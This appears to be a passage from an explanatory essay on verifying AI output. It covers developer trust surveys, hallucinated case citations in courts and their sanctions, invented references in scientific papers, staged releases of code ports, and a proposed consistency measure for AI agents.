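People can use a checking tool and still make a bad decision. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but many still relied on the chatbot too much. Participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when it was wrong. Some checked an answer by asking the chatbot that had written it. In the cost model, a check like this still takes time but catches far fewer than 90% of errors.

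Programmers have more experience of checking AI's work, and their trust in it has fallen as their use of it has grown. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents a survey of more than 49,000 developers. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 84% of them used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, but only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output, down from 43%. Most spent more time fixing AI-generated code than they had expected.

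Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, concludes that developers use AI for drafts but verify and debug the code themselves. The survey supports this only indirectly, because it measures what developers think of the code, not how much of it they read. It also recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's own channels, so it over-represents the site's most active users. Experienced engineers porting the Copilot runtime merged hundreds of thousands of lines that no person had read in full.

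### Invented cases in court

Lawyers and people who represent themselves cite earlier cases to support their arguments. A chatbot may invent such a case, but checking whether it exists takes seconds. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service, run by the non-profit Free Law Project, that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones. Court filings therefore show what happens when a quick check exists but nobody uses it.

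Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). There were 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

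Part of the decline may disappear as more decisions are added to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves 944 from before this year, so more than 200 older decisions seem to have been added late. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too. If most of the decline is real, though, better tools have reduced these errors faster than any loss of vigilance has increased them.

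Most of the people involved represented themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 decisions that involved licensed lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the US entries in October. Of the 587 that involved a lawyer, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. An entry may record only a warning. The database leaves out invented cases that no judge noticed, so it cannot show what share of AI-assisted filings are faulty.

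When lawyers don't check AI-assisted filings, other people bear the consequences first. A New York judge, Linda Kevins, warned that invented cases waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money, according to the news story *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Sanctions shift some of the cost back to the lawyer who could have checked. In another New York case, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

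The problem also affects professionals outside the United States. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had made up. A senior crown prosecutor also cited a case that did not exist. According to the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search. Nobody had looked it up before the hearing, which fits what Chapekis and colleagues found about Overviews.

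Having a policy on AI does not replace checking the work. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a law firm that had adopted rules on AI and trained over 200 of its staff. The lawyer who led the firm's AI subcommittee still filed a document with quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. When told of this, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

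The cases in that filing were real, so a search for invented citations would have found nothing. Hicks matches four kinds of legal mistake with what catches them:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | An automatic lookup |
| The case exists but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A later decision has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |
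| The argument gives up a point the client could have kept | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

If automatic lookups become routine, invented cases should become rare, but a lookup cannot catch the other three mistakes.

### Invented references in science

Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. By a conservative estimate, papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers and more common among small teams and early-career authors.

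Journals and the moderators of preprints (papers released before peer review) caught only a fraction of the false references. Reviewers assess a paper's argument and may have no reason to look up its fortieth reference, especially if each paper contains only one or two false ones. A program could look up every reference, as the audit shows, and a publisher could spread its cost over thousands of papers. Without such a program, most of the harm falls on later readers and on models that learn from the papers. Consultants make such mistakes too. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, reports that KPMG's own publication on AI was full of hallucinations.

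### Practices for ports

A team planning to port code to another language should build and test the check before the agents write any code. Anthropic recommends first identifying which existing tests can carry over to the new language, then having separate agents compare the rewritten tests with the originals to make sure none checks less than before.

Even a good check misses some faults, so a team can also release the port in stages. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and a hidden fault affects one in 10,000. About 100 requests a day fail if the new version handles all the traffic, but only about one fails if it handles 1%. The smaller release limits the harm, but engineers see fewer failures, so they have to run it for longer. Comparing both versions on copies of live requests, as Anthropic did for its Messages API, avoids this tradeoff because customers keep receiving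 the old version's replies.

Staged release works only if the team can return to the old version. Before release, the team can delete a failed port and lose little more than computing time. After release, the team can go back only if the old version is still ready to run and the new one hasn't changed stored data into a form the old one can't read.

### Practices for chatbots

Once a reader has acted on a wrong answer, correcting it does not undo the harm. A voter who stayed home because of a wrong deadline cannot vote after the election. Chatbot operators therefore have to do more to prevent errors before an answer appears.

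One option is to limit the chatbot to maintained sources. The Free Law Project lets people connect an AI assistant to its court records, so the assistant can look up real cases instead of recalling them. This helps with invented cases, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools built on such sources still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. In Vaquill's count of US entries that involved a lawyer, 117 listed the AI tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those listed a product sold to lawyers.

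For questions about rights or health, an operator can build in a rule that sends users to an official page, much as Google replaced many of its election answers with links. Users can't easily get the same result by asking for sources. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that adding "List your Sources" to the question raised the average number of citations from 16.6 to 19.9, but raised the share from government and public bodies by only 2.1 percentage points. Users lose the convenience of a direct answer, so the rule suits questions where a mistake could do serious harm and an official page exists.

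The operator can also make somebody responsible for the check. A 2026 change to one US state's court rules requires anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities it cites exist and that the citations are accurate. A judge can then hold that person responsible for a mistake, whatever tool produced it.

### Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

Before an operator lets an agent act without review, it needs to know more than the agent's average score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose separate measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For consistency, they run the agent several times on each task. If *p* is its success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is

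(2*p* − 1)²,

and they average this over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Because repeated failure also counts as consistent, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 80% on 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds on the same 80 tasks and always fails on the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task.

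| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks right on all five of five attempts | 80 | About 33 |
| Tasks right on at least one of five attempts | 80 | Nearly 100 |

Agent A is easier to use safely without a check on each result, because the operator can find out which 20 tasks it fails and give them to a person. Agent B is better if there is a strict automatic check, because it can try again until it succeeds. This is another reason inconsistency does less harm in a port than in a chatbot's answers, since most people ask a question once and use whatever answer they get.

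Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times each on two sets of tasks. One set, GAIA, has 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web. The other simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 original tasks because the rest contained errors. The models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially over that time, but overall reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, even though the researchers set most models to vary their output as little as possible.

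Most agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when someone rephrased the instructions. Newer models estimated their own success rate better on average. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed, so an operator could not rely on their confidence to select results for review. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

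The researchers tested only two sets of tasks, with one agent program for each, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions. Stronger models have appeared since. But the method does not depend on these results. The researchers suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial to production, as aviation authorities do before a system enters service. They would set higher requirements for agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it issues refunds unattended.

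They also keep safety out of the overall score, because an average would hide rare but severe harm. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average.

### Compared with what people would otherwise use

The cost model at the start assumes that people who don't use the chatbot make no mistakes. If their usual method has an error rate of *e*₀, the average gain from an unchecked answer is

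20 − 600(*e* − *e*₀).

When the chatbot and the usual method are both wrong 5% of the time, the user gains the full 20 minutes. With the chatbot's error rate still at 5%, using it causes a net loss only if the usual method is wrong less than about 1.7% of the time. Few people are that accurate on unfamiliar questions when they ask a friend or skim a few web pages.

Some evidence supports this defence of unchecked answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% of questions about the news correctly and GPT-5 85.0%. In an earlier experiment, people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from their own searches. Charlotin, who has collected more than 2,000 court cases with hallucinated material, does not think that is many, all things considered, or that hallucinations are a major problem. People also seem to be more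 sceptical when the stakes are higher, since participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment trusted medical answers less, however the answers were labelled.

The argument is weaker when the user's gain harms someone else. A person who files a claim with invented cases may have saved hours, while the opposing side pays a lawyer to search for those cases. The argument also depends on the user's alternatives. Hicks points out that many people use AI in court because they can't get a lawyer, so their alternative may be no help at all. A voter in Michigan, by contrast, can read the state's own page for free in a few minutes.
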